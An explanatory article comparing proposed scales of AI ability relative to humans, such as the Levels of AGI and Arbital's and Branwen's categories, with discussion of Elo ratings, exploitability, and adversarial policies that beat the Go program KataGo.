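# Scales of AI ability relative to human performance, in ordinary and adversarial play

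## What does it mean to say that a machine is better than people at a task?

Researchers commonly measure artificial intelligence by comparing programs with people. A program is subhuman at a task until it matches a typical person. It may then reach the level of an expert, and it becomes superhuman when it is better than the best humans. The highest level is optimal play, which no player could improve on. Several authors have proposed scales like this, and much of the evidence for placing programs on them comes from games: chess, Go, poker, checkers, and the video games StarCraft II and Dota 2.

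The Go program KataGo is hard to place on a single scale of ability relative to people. Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program in 2022, and Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that at its stronger settings it played far above any human professional. They also trained a second program to search for weaknesses in KataGo's play, and it found one. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author whom Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* described as a strong amateur, learned to exploit the weakness from that program's games. According to *Human games*, a collection of game records from the research group FAR AI, he beat a top KataGo bot on a public Go server in 14 of 15 games, with no computer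 help while he played. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead with which a top human would beat practically anyone.

KataGo is superhuman in ordinary play, where the human tries to win as he would against any strong human. The version Pelrine faced was clearly not superhuman in adversarial play, where the human chooses moves to exploit that particular machine's weaknesses. A claim that a machine is "superhuman" can be true but misleading if it omits the kind of play, which humans the machine beats, the version of the task, or the measure of success.

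### Why games became the standard test

Such details are hard to specify outside games. For example, there is no agreed way to tell which of two negotiators is better, or by how much. A board game has rules that define the legal moves and a result that needs no judge, so a program and a person can attempt exactly the same task. In competitive games, organisers also turn each player's results into a rating, a number that rises with playing strength, so researchers can look up how good the people a machine has beaten were.

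Judging whether a program is better than people at a game depends on having ranked human players to compare it with. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2025) describes Obscuro, a program for Fog of War chess, a variant in which each player sees only part of the board. In April 2025 the site chess.com had 19,150 active players of this variant, some of them experts. A related game, reconnaissance blind chess, has also attracted AI research, but people don't play it competitively, so even a superb program would have no human champion to be compared with.

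Programs also never tire, so they can play more games against each other, which makes the statistics more reliable. Evidence from games against people is nearly always scarcer. Obscuro played 1,000 games against the previous best program, scoring 85.1%, but its main series against people of varying skill had 117 games.

### Which people, and which version of the task

What counts as typical human performance depends on the group measured. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reported that the mean rating on Lichess, a free chess site, was 1525 and that only a tenth of players were rated above 2000. The typical adult would presumably do much worse, since these players chose to join a chess site. A program rated 2000 there would outplay most members but have very little chance against a grandmaster.

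Obscuro's results show that a program's score depends on which people it plays. It scored 97% against players rated 1450 to 2006 and 80% against the world's top-ranked player. Only the second result helps establish whether the program is superhuman, and it comes from a single opponent.

The human in the comparison may also have had help from tools. Pelrine played without assistance, but he had first studied the games of a program whose strongest version took about 2,200 GPU-days to train (one GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). Whether he counts as an unaided human depends on whether preparation counts as aid. Human competitors routinely prepare for each other. Berg notes in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* that chess players often plan around an opponent's favourite openings, which can dramatically influence the result. By that standard, Pelrine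 did nothing unusual, and a program that can beat only people who have never studied it has passed an easier test than human champions regularly face.

The version of the task also needs to be specified carefully, including the speed of play. Lichess rates players separately at each pace, from 30 seconds per player for a whole game up to more than 15 minutes. The World Chess Federation, FIDE (2023), requires at least 120 minutes per player for its standard ratings whenever either player is rated 2400 or higher. Obscuro's series against people of varying skill gave each side three minutes plus two seconds a move. That is a good test of fast Fog of War chess, but it doesn't show how the same people would do with two hours to think.

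### Self-play and search

The machine also has versions, and for game programs the difference in strength between them can be enormous. Understanding why requires a rough idea of how a program like KataGo learns and picks a move.

KataGo is built around a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose internal numbers are adjusted during training. Given a board position, the network produces a list of promising moves and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo learns by self-play, which means playing games against copies of itself. In each game it looks ahead before choosing a move. Training then shifts the network's suggestions towards the moves that looked best after looking ahead, and its winning estimates towards the game's actual result. The improved network plays the next batch of games. The version that Wang and colleagues attacked had trained on about 57 million self-play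 games.

KataGo looks ahead by a process called search. It follows a likely move and a likely reply, evaluates the resulting position, and then goes back to try another line. Each position it examines is called a visit, and more visits per move make it stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that with no search, the network plays like a weak professional. At 8 visits per move, it would rank among the world's top 500 players. Above about 128, it is superhuman in ordinary play, and at 512 it is more than 600 rating points above the best human. The network is the same in every case, so the claim that KataGo is superhuman is incomplete without the number of visits.

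Self-play also affects which mistakes survive. Training tends to remove a weakness that is easy to stumble on, because the program loses games when it comes up. But a weakness that the program's own style of play never leads to can remain through millions of games, because the program's only opponent has the same habits.

### Scoring, and the Elo formula

One of the four choices is how to keep score, and different measures can disagree. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained chess programs that choose moves without any search, and tested them on both puzzles and whole games. Their smallest program solved 88.9% of the puzzles, and part of the network from Leela Chess Zero, an established chess engine, solved 88.6% when it also ran without search. In a tournament among programs, however, Leela's network was rated 267 points higher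 than their smallest program.

What 267 points means depends on the rating system. The standard one is named after Arpad Elo, the physics professor who devised it for chess. Players get 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. If one player's rating is *d* points above the other's, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

If two players have equal ratings, *d* = 0 and 10⁰ = 1, so the formula gives E = 1/2. For a 400-point lead, the power of ten is 10⁻¹ = 0.1, so E = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. For an 800-point lead, it is 10⁻² = 0.01, so E = 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The 267-point gap between the two chess programs gives the higher-rated one an expected score of 0.82, well above the 0.5 expected at equal ratings.

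The divisor of 400 in the Elo formula is mostly an accident of history. *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), a set of course notes from the University at Buffalo, explains that the US Chess Federation already treated 200 points as the width of one class of player. With a divisor of 400, a player with a 200-point lead has an expected score of about 76%, close to 75%.

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it can differ from the chance of winning. An E of 0.75 could come from winning three games in four and losing the fourth, or from winning half and drawing half. The difference matters at the top of chess, because Berg found that evenly matched players rated above 2500 draw around half their games. The formula also leaves out the advantage of moving first, which Berg puts at about 35 rating points among strong humans.

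The Elo formula still fits real games fairly well. ChessBase's *The Elo rating system* reports that favourites scored 88.2% in 836 games with a rating gap of exactly 400 points. The formula gives 90.9%, and the slightly different table that FIDE uses gives 92%. In a much larger set of human games, Berg also found that underdogs did slightly better than expected, but in games between chess engines they did worse than expected.

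The formula flattens out at the top, which makes it hard to measure how strong a very strong machine is. A lead of 800 rating points gives an expected score of 0.990 per game, and a lead of 1,200 gives 0.999. Over a hundred games, the expected scores differ by less than one game point. Once a program wins nearly every game against the best humans, more games against humans reveal almost nothing about how far above them it is. Testers therefore rate chess engines against other engines. One such list, which *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites for 19 April 2026, rated Stockfish at 3652 and Leela Chess Zero at 3444. Magnus Carlsen's highest FIDE rating is 2882, but it cannot validly be subtracted from the engines' ratings, because the engines earned theirs in a separate pool of players and the two scales have no common zero.

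### What a rating leaves out

A rating summarizes only a player's results against the opponents they have faced. After each game, the rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a fixed step size, 10 for top players under FIDE's rules.

Even among humans, a player's rating can rise because of the choice of opponents rather than better play. In September 2025 the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gained nine points by winning 11 games against players rated no higher than 2250, according to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025). He played them at two US state championships to reach the number of games he needed to qualify for another event. FIDE's rules at the time treated any rating gap above 400 points as 400, so his expected score was 0.92 per game, each win earned 10 × 0.08 = 0.8 points, and eleven wins earned nearly nine. FIDE then abolished the cap for players rated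 2650 and above.

A player's rating depends on its opponents, and this effect can be far larger for machines than for people. Ruoss and colleagues trained chess programs that play without search. The largest earned a fast-chess rating of 2895 on Lichess when it played only humans and 2299 when it played only bots. If two players on the same scale were that far apart, the stronger would be expected to score about 97% against the weaker. Here both ratings belong to the same program, so they don't measure the same thing.

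Because Elo gives each player a single number, it also assumes that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) identifies this assumption as the system's central limitation. It fails in Go, where results can form a loop: the program that found a weakness in KataGo beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and a novice beats the program. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) shows that Elo scores can put two players in the wrong order even in some games without such loops.

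Average-case performance is how well a program does against the opponents and situations it typically meets, while worst-case performance is how well it does when an opponent picks the situations most damaging to it. Suppose a program beats 999 out of every 1,000 opponents and always loses to the remaining one. Its average score is 99.9% and its worst-case score is zero. If that one opponent publishes the winning method, the average starts to fall too, even though the program has not changed. An Elo rating measures average-case performance, so it gives very little information about how the program would do against a strategy that nobody in the pool has tried.

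The estimate that KataGo is superhuman is a good example because Wang and colleagues set out every step of it. They started from an older program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. From this they inferred a win rate of at least 90% against the best living player, which put the program 400 points above his rating of 3845. This is a little generous, since 20 straight wins guarantee a win rate of only about 83% at the usual 95% confidence, or a lead of some 277 points. They then added and subtracted rating gaps between programs to reach ratings for KataGo of about 2738 without search and about 4500 at 512 visits. Lowering the starting figure by a hundred-odd points would still leave KataGo at 512 visits some 500 points above every human, so the conclusion holds comfortably for ordinary play. But in none of the games behind the estimate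 was either side looking for a flaw specific to the other. Pelrine later beat KataGo at 100,000 visits a move, a setting at which, by the same arithmetic, he would have had practically no chance.

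## Which scales of machine ability have been proposed?

There are at least six scales for rating the ability of a program such as KataGo. Most of them share a set of terms, with "superhuman" near the top, but they use different tests to decide when each term applies.

### Counting the people a machine beats

The simplest scale has five classes. A machine is sub-human at a task if it performs worse than most humans, par-human if it performs about as well as most, high-human if it performs better than most, super-human if it performs better than all, and optimal if nothing could perform better. Machines are usually said to have become super-human at chess in about 1997 on a supercomputer and about 2006 on a personal computer, and at Go in 2017. They have so far reached only high-human ability at Dota 2 and StarCraft II. They are optimal at tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and checkers.

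The five classes are easy to understand but cover very unequal ranges of ability. Human chess ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to 2882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). The high-human class would include both a program slightly better than the typical player and one that beats everyone alive except the world champion.

A scale from Google DeepMind divides this range more finely. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, proposed the "Levels of AGI", a framework for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. The framework also considers how wide a range of tasks a system can do, but its performance levels apply to single tasks too:

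- **Level 0, No AI:** ordinary software, such as a calculator program.
- **Level 1, Emerging:** equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human.
- **Level 2, Competent:** at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, which means doing at least as well as the middle of that group.
- **Level 3, Expert:** at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults.
- **Level 4, Virtuoso:** at least the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The examples are Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.
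- **Level 5, Superhuman:** better than 100% of humans. The game-playing examples are Stockfish and AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program.

The percentiles depend heavily on who counts as a skilled adult. Morris and colleagues say the comparison group should have the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would compare a machine only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. The equivalent group in chess is less clear. If it is the members of Lichess, a program needs a rating of about 2000 there to be Expert, because a tenth of players are rated higher. If it is every adult who knows how the pieces move, a considerably weaker program would presumably qualify.

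The paper does not apply this rule strictly. It estimates that the image generator DALL-E 2 is at the Expert level because its images are better than most people can draw. But most people are not skilled at drawing, so the rule excludes them from the comparison group.

The scale also has only one level, Virtuoso, between the 99th percentile and the top, which is the most interesting part of the range for following a program's progress against champions. Chess.com has 19,150 active players of Fog of War chess, for example, so the best 1% are about 190 people. A program that played as well as the 190th of them would be a Virtuoso, and so would one that lost only to the top player.

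The levels are still in use. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of ways to measure AI systems, reproduces the thresholds. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, describes the framework as a first step and proposes to follow it with a taxonomy of the human mental abilities that an AGI should match. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize the framework's treatment of breadth, which has only two settings, narrow and general, but they repeat the performance levels unchanged.

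### Winning, and how often

Two more scales come from Arbital, an online reference site to which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was a main contributor. The shorter one dates from June 2016. Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, lists subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman and optimal performance. Its first two levels and its last are close to those of the five-class scale. What it adds is a division of "superhuman" into two:

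- A weakly superhuman machine is better than all humans most of the time, and better than most humans all of the time.
- A strongly superhuman machine is better than all humans by a significant margin.

The scale allows for a machine that is the best player in the world but still loses games. "Weakly superhuman" roughly describes Obscuro's results at Fog of War chess, where it finished well ahead of the top-ranked human but dropped some points. The definition of "strongly superhuman" gives no number, so whoever applies it has to decide what counts as a significant margin. A lead of either 200 or 400 Elo points would be a defensible threshold.

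Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal* gives the longer list, with eight levels. Unlike the shorter list, it is meant to describe how capable a machine is relative to the people who program or operate it, in order to identify the level at which particular safety problems would first appear.

| Level | Criterion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly infrahuman | The machine can do nothing that its operators cannot do | Chess in 1966, against a human master |
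| Infrahuman | It is definitely weaker but makes some surprising moves | Chess in 1986, against a human master |
| Par-human | It sometimes wins and sometimes loses | Chess in 1991 on a home computer, against a strong amateur |
| High-human | It performs as well as exceptionally competent humans | Chess just before 1996 |
| Superhuman | It always wins | Chess in 2006 |
| Efficient | Human advice adds nothing to its competence | Chess in about 2016 |
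| Strongly superhuman | It is far beyond humans, or wins in ways they do not understand | Arithmetic; the first signs in Go in 2017 |
| Optimal | It performs perfectly | Checkers in 2007 |

The two lowest levels, strictly infrahuman and infrahuman, have no counterpart on the other scales. An operator can foresee every tactic of a strictly infrahuman machine. An infrahuman machine may produce a tactic that the operator didn't expect, but its overall results are no surprise.

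The chess dates compare machines with different levels of human player, so they do not record one steady climb. The 1966 and 1986 comparisons use a master, while the 1991 comparison uses a strong amateur playing against a home computer. A program that was par-human against that amateur might still have been infrahuman against a master.

"Always wins" is also a much stricter test than being better than all humans. Read literally, it would exclude a program that drew one game in a thousand with a grandmaster, and draws are common in top-level chess. It describes matches better than single games, because by 2006 a human champion could no longer expect to win a match against a good program.

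### Whether human help still adds anything

In a section of *Miscellaneous*, a collection of his short essays, the writer Gwern Branwen divides machine ability into four phases: subhuman, human, superhuman and ultrahuman. In the human phase, a machine is better than many or most of the people who attempt the task. In the superhuman phase, it is better than the best human but can still benefit from a human's advice. It becomes ultrahuman when no human can improve its results and anyone who tries only interferes.

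The section discusses the end of advanced chess, a form of the game in which each player is a human working with a chess program. Such a team never has to do worse than its program, because the human can always play the move the program recommends. The human makes a difference only by overruling the program, so a chess program is ultrahuman if a skilled player who sometimes overrules it scores no better than the program does alone.

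Branwen thinks the distinction matters because the phases have different economic effects, which he illustrates with calculating machines. Blaise Pascal's calculator was ingenious but sold only a handful of units and changed little. Later mechanical calculators were as fast and accurate as a typical clerk, and businesses bought many of them to check and assist their staff. In the superhuman phase, people stopped doing the arithmetic themselves but still decided which sums to do and whether the answers made sense, so the machines made them more productive. The Manhattan Project, for example, had calculators but still needed many human "computers". Programmable digital computers then took over the whole job, and the occupation disappeared. In economic terms, superhuman machines complement human workers, while ultrahuman machines substitute for them.

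Arbital's word for the ultrahuman level is "efficient", which it borrows from the idea of an efficient market. The average investor can't tell in advance that a share price is too low, because if it were obvious, the price would already have risen. Yudkowsky extends this to choices. Let *U* be whatever a machine is trying to maximize, such as its score in a game, and let π₀ and π₁ be two possible plans. Suppose someone predicts that the machine will follow π₀, but people can find a π₁ for which, as far as they can tell,

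$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_0] < \mathbb{E}[U \mid \pi_1]$$

This means π₁ has the higher expected result. If the machine is efficient relative to humans, the prediction is probably wrong, and the machine won't follow π₀. It might follow π₁, or it might have found something better that nobody else has thought of.

The same idea applies to estimates. An efficient machine may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun, but no human can predict that its answer will be too low.

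These definitions are similar, but a program can meet Branwen's without meeting Yudkowsky's. For example, a grandmaster might overrule a chess program ten times over a hundred games, correcting three mistakes and spoiling seven good moves. The advice does harm on balance, so the program is ultrahuman by Branwen's test. But it doesn't meet Yudkowsky's condition, which rules out any choice that a human could recognize as a mistake. Because Branwen's test concerns average results, a program could pass it and still have a weakness for an opponent to exploit.

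It is also hard to say when a machine crosses this line. Arbital gives a date of about 2016 for chess, with a note asking readers for a citation. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge dates the end of the superhuman phase to 2020. Branwen estimated, in a comment reposted in *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018), that human help had remained useful for barely a decade in chess and at most a year in Go.

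### Distance from perfect play

"Optimal" is the only level whose definition doesn't mention people. In a game like tic-tac-toe, one can work backwards from every finished position and label each earlier one as a win, a draw or a loss under perfect play by both sides. An optimal player never makes a move that turns a win into a draw or a draw into a loss. No opponent, human or machine, can get a better result against it than the labelled one.

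Nobody has completed this calculation for chess or full-sized Go, so we can't directly measure how far the best programs are from perfect play. Arbital quotes a guess from Go players who had faced AlphaGo. They had thought they were one or two stones weaker than God, but now believed the gap was more like three or four. A "stone" is a free extra stone at the start, the usual handicap between players of different strengths. The guess is only an impression, but it suggests that AlphaGo had revealed possibilities in Go that the best players had not suspected.

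The best possible performance at a task limits how far a machine could surpass humans. According to Arbital, only knowledge of that limit can rule out a strongly superhuman machine. No machine can play tic-tac-toe better than a careful human, but a machine can do arithmetic billions of times faster than a person.

### The scales side by side

The table compares these five scales with one that has a separate stage for adversarial play.

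| Scale | Levels, from lowest to highest | Criteria | Examples from games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five classes | Sub-human, par-human, high-human, super-human, optimal | Share of humans beaten; perfect play at the top | Chess super-human in about 1997; checkers optimal |
| Yudkowsky's short list | Subhuman, par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman, optimal | Share of humans beaten, how often and by how much; perfect play at the top | Tic-tac-toe optimal |
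| Arbital's longer list | Strictly infrahuman, infrahuman, par-human, high-human, superhuman, efficient, strongly superhuman, optimal | Mostly match results; then human help; perfect play at the top | Chess superhuman in 2006 and efficient in about 2016 |
| Branwen's phases | Subhuman, human, superhuman, ultrahuman | Share of humans beaten; human help at the top | Advanced chess, as a test of human help |
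| Morris and colleagues' levels | No AI, Emerging, Competent, Expert, Virtuoso, Superhuman | Share of skilled adults beaten; all humans at the top | Deep Blue and AlphaGo Virtuoso; Stockfish and AlphaZero Superhuman |
| Scale with an adversarial stage | Four stages | Match results, including against the best humans when they know the machine and try to exploit it | KataGo's losses to Pelrine bear on the adversarial stage |

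The scales use four criteria, each requiring different evidence. Measuring the share of humans that a machine beats requires a ranked population of players, while match results require games against the best of them. To find out whether human help still improves a machine's play, testers would have to compare the machine playing alone with the same machine advised by a human. Only mathematical analysis of the game can establish perfect play, because a program could win a million games without meeting an opponent able to exploit its mistakes.

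### Where the order breaks down

A machine can reach one level of a scale without having passed all the levels below it. In tic-tac-toe, a program that never makes a mistake is optimal, but as Arbital points out, it is not superhuman. Most people can learn to play perfectly after a little practice, and then every game is a draw. On the five-class scale, the program is both optimal and par-human. It would also pass Branwen's test for ultrahuman play against a perfect opponent, since no advice could improve on a draw.

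The order can also fail in the other direction. According to Arbital, a machine could be strongly superhuman at a complicated game without being efficient, because it sometimes makes moves that human masters can see are wrong. KataGo fits this description well. In its losses to Pelrine, it misjudged the safety of large groups of stones, and a human adviser who knew about the weakness could have warned it.

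KataGo's weakness is a reason to doubt The Algorithmic Bridge's placement of Go, which it calls ultrahuman along with chess and poker. The same essay places image-recognition systems one phase lower, at superhuman, partly because people may still be able to help them against adversarial attacks. By that reasoning, a Go program with KataGo's weakness also belongs at superhuman.

An optimal player can still benefit from advice when judged by its results against ordinary opponents. In a drawn position, several moves may preserve the draw, and a perfect player has no reason to prefer any of them. A human who knows the opponent might recommend the one that sets a trap. Such advice can turn some draws into wins, though it can't improve the result the player is guaranteed. "Optimal" therefore refers to a player's worst-case result. In a tournament full of weak players, an imperfect player who is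 good at setting traps could finish above a perfect one.

### One machine, several labels

Deep Blue's classification depends heavily on the scale used. Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three in its 1997 match against Kasparov. On the five-class scale, this marked the arrival of super-human chess. On Yudkowsky's short list, Deep Blue was weakly superhuman at best, since it only narrowly beat one man over six games. Morris and colleagues call it a Virtuoso. Arbital's longer list places it between the high-human programs of just before 1996 and the superhuman ones of 2006. Measured against Kasparov alone, Deep Blue was par-human by that list's definitions, because it sometimes won, sometimes lost and finished barely ahead.

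People also disagree when they use the same scale. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) repeats the percentile thresholds of Morris and colleagues but rates AlphaGo superhuman, while they rate it Virtuoso. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which comes from Google DeepMind, as does the paper by Morris and colleagues, describes Deep Blue as an early example of superhuman performance. It describes Go the same way, citing the same two AlphaGo papers that Morris and colleagues cite for their lower rating. Morris and colleagues say that their placements are approximate and that firm ones would need a standard set of tests. But since experts disagree on labels even for such famous programs with public results, a label alone is weak evidence about a less familiar system.

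The scales classify calculators differently. On Branwen's scale, calculating machines reached the ultrahuman level. Arbital gives machine arithmetic as an example of strongly superhuman ability, but Morris and colleagues put calculator software at Level 0 because they don't count it as AI.

### Why people dispute the term "human-level"

All these scales have a middle region, commonly called "human-level", where a machine is about as good as people. This region is wide, although the name suggests a single level. In chess, a beginner rated 800 is 2,082 Elo points below the human record of 2882. By the Elo formula, taken at face value, the beginner would score about one point in 160,000 games against a player with the record rating. Both players are human, so a program rated anywhere between them could be called human-level.

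AI Impacts estimates that chess programs took about 49 years to go from the level of a human beginner to superhuman play. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* gives an estimate of about two decades for backgammon. A claim that a program has "reached human level" could refer to the beginning or the end of such a period.

Arbital objects to the term for a different reason. "Human-level AI" suggests a machine with a human's balance of abilities, about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic. Such a machine is unlikely, since computers were vastly better than people at arithmetic long before they could hold a conversation. Arbital adds that the phrase tends to derail discussions because someone always points this out. It prefers "par-human", which applies to one kind of task at a time.

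Some writers also use "human-level AI" to mean artificial general intelligence, which confuses human-level performance with generality. Deep Blue played chess as well as the world champion but could do nothing else. In principle, a machine could also have general intelligence and still be worse than people at nearly everything. The two properties are easy to confuse because humans are the only familiar example of general intelligence at anything near the human level.

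Replacing the word doesn't settle which people to compare a machine with, or what help to allow them. Morris and colleagues leave open whether the humans should have tools, including AI tools, and suggest that the answer may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, the useful comparison is with a person driving a modern car with safety aids, because that is what the machine would replace.

In chess, the influence of tools can no longer be removed completely, even when the human plays alone, because top players study with chess programs. AI Impacts notes that the record human rating is probably higher than it would have been without them. The best human level, against which people measure chess programs, therefore depends partly on those programs, and it can rise while an older program's strength stays the same.

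## What changes when people play to exploit the machine?

People can also learn to beat one particular machine without getting any better at the game in general. Of the scales compared above, only the one with an adversarial stage makes room for this. It is an informal proposal, a few sentences long, with four stages:

1. The machine performs worse than the best humans. This covers a lot of ground, and such machines can still be useful.
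2. The machine beats the best humans on normal versions of the task.
3. People find weaknesses in the machine and win by exploiting them.
4. The machine wins even when people try to exploit it.

Chess is the usual example of the last stage, where machines stay dominant even under adversarial play. KataGo's losses to Pelrine put it in the adversarial stage, and AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, may belong there too. A machine can skip the adversarial stage if nobody ever finds a way to exploit it.

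A machine can enter the adversarial stage without changing, because somebody only has to find a weakness. KataGo came out in 2019, and for years professionals and enthusiasts played against it and used it to analyse their games. Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weaknesses before they did. KataGo presumably had these weaknesses all along, but in 2021 no result contradicted the belief that it would withstand deliberate exploitation. So a long record of wins in ordinary play, even against thousands of people, is weak evidence about adversarial play.

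### Where the losses come from

Suppose a machine beats an opponent in 95% of their games, while the best human beats the same opponent in 90%. People often call a machine superhuman on evidence like this, and in ordinary play they are probably right. But these win rates don't show why the machine fails to win the other 5% of its games.

The machine might make occasional mistakes at unpredictable moments, which an opponent can't do much to exploit because he can't cause them. Or it might lose whenever the game reaches a certain kind of position, which normally comes up in about one game in twenty. An opponent who learns to steer towards such positions can make them come up far more often.

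Let *r* be the probability that he reaches one. Suppose that he always wins when he does, and wins 5% of the time when he doesn't. His overall chance of winning is

$$r + 0.05\,(1-r)$$

With *r* = 0.9, this is 0.9 + 0.005 = 0.905. The machine that used to win 95% of the games now wins 9.5%. The opponent doesn't even have to be especially good at steering, because the formula reaches one half at *r* ≈ 0.47. (The 5% hardly matters here. If all the machine's ordinary losses came from the bad positions, he would win nothing elsewhere and still take 90% of the games.)

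Training can make this kind of weakness more likely because it reinforces whatever raises a program's average result against its training opponents. If those opponents never exploit a serious weakness, training will favor a style that has the weakness but wins 95% of games over one that has no such weakness but wins 90%. Human competitors often accept a slightly weaker approach that is harder to exploit, particularly in tournaments.

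### Two people instead of one rating

One way to show such a weakness is to compare the machine with two people. The first is the highest-ranked person it beats more than 40% of the time, and the second is the lowest-ranked person who beats it more than 60% of the time.

If there are no draws, anyone the machine beats more than 40% of the time must beat it less than 60% of the time, so everyone scores either above or below 60% against it (apart from anyone who scores exactly 60%). If the Elo formula described the results perfectly, a 60% score would correspond to a rating about 70 points above the machine's, and the strongest person who scores below 60% would rank next to the weakest person who scores above it. For KataGo, these two people are far apart. In ordinary play it would beat the best player in the world, but Pelrine, an amateur, could beat it almost every time. The distance between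 the two people gives a rough idea of how misleading the machine's rating is.

The weakest human who can beat a machine is much harder to identify than the strongest human it can beat. Researchers can find the strongest by arranging a match with a champion, but the weakest might be someone who has never tried, or who would succeed after a week of lessons. The measured skill level of the weakest winner can therefore fall steeply as a method of attack spreads, and it is undefined for a machine that nobody beats.

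### Exploitability

Exploitability measures worst-case performance without mentioning people. It applies to games with two players in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Write *v*(π, σ) for the average result of a player who uses strategy π against an opponent who uses σ, and *v*\* for the result when both sides play perfectly. The exploitability of π is

$$\varepsilon(\pi) = v^{*} - \min_{\sigma} v(\pi,\sigma)$$

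The minimum corresponds to the opponent who does the most damage, whose strategy game theorists call the best response. In games like chess, where one side moves first, one averages over both sides. A perfect strategy has an exploitability of zero.

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to work by hand. Count a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a tie as 0, so that perfect play by both sides gives 0. Now take a player who throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each:

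| Reply | Wins | Loses | Average gain per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Always paper | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Always scissors | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Paper is the best reply, and mixing in other throws would reduce the opponent's average gain. The player's worst average result is therefore −0.25 a game, so the exploitability is 0.25. Always throwing rock has an exploitability of 1, and throwing each a third of the time has an exploitability of 0.

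Ordinary results can hide this weakness. The rock-heavy player gains 0.25 a game against someone who always throws scissors, while a perfect player would break even. The rock-heavy player also breaks even against a perfect player. The weakness shows only when an opponent notices the extra rocks and switches to paper.

Even a very good opponent may reveal only part of a weakness. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a program to play Leduc poker, a toy version of the game. It lost 0.72 units a game against a strategy from CFR+, an algorithm that approaches perfect play. Its exploitability, which they could calculate exactly because the game is so small, was 2.39, more than three times as much. By this measure, the program was slightly worse than a player who chose every action at random. The loss to CFR+ was smaller because a near-perfect strategy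 is designed to limit its own losses. It gains from whatever mistakes the other side happens to make, but it isn't designed to seek them out.

An exact calculation has to cover every decision that either player could face. According to Timbers and colleagues, this is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. Researchers can still get a partial answer by training a second program to approximate the best response. Once they fix the machine's strategy, the machine becomes part of the second program's environment, and the second program can learn by trial and error how to beat it. A program trained to beat one particular program is called an adversarial policy.

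An adversarial policy's win rate gives a lower bound on the machine's exploitability, since a better policy might win more. In a game without draws, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, with each player taking each side half the time, perfect play gives an average of 0.5. If an adversarial policy wins 90% of the games, the machine averages 0.1, so its exploitability is at least 0.4 out of a possible 0.5.

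A low figure from this method is much weaker evidence than a high one. Timbers and colleagues also tried the method on a poker player who simply calls every bet. Their program won only 69% of what it could have, even against this very simple strategy.

Exploitability has another limitation, which is serious in games like chess. Timbers and colleagues compare a strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play with a program that always resigns. Both have the maximum exploitability, because the best possible opponent beats either one every time. But the clever line might take years to find. Timbers and colleagues suggest also measuring how hard a machine is to exploit, for example by how much training an adversarial policy needs.

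### Loops, and why self-play can leave them in place

Wang and colleagues wanted an adversary that beat KataGo by exploiting it, not by being stronger at Go overall. They therefore wanted it to lose to some player whom KataGo could beat. That result is evidence that the adversary is using a specific weakness, since an adversary that was stronger overall should beat the third player too.

A game without such loops is transitive. By the definition in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), where *u*(A, B) is A's average gain against B, a game is non-transitive if it has even one case where

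$$u(A,B) > 0,\quad u(B,C) > 0,\quad u(A,C) \le 0$$

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) proved in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that a wide class of two-player games can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. Most real games have both. In the transitive part, every player has a rating and the result depends only on the difference between ratings. In the cyclic part, every player's wins against some opponents balance out their losses against others, so a single rating can't describe this part at all.

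Self-play works well in a transitive game, where a new version of a program that beats the last one also beats all the earlier ones, so the program keeps improving. In a game that isn't transitive, such as rock-paper-scissors, the program can end up back where it started even if each version beats the previous one every time. Suppose the current version always throws rock. Training against it produces a version that always throws paper, then one that always throws scissors, and then one that always throws rock again.

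A machine that has beaten every known opponent could still lose to one that nobody has tried. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that rock and paper on their own look like a simple ranking with paper on top. Games between those two throws don't reveal that scissors exists and beats paper.

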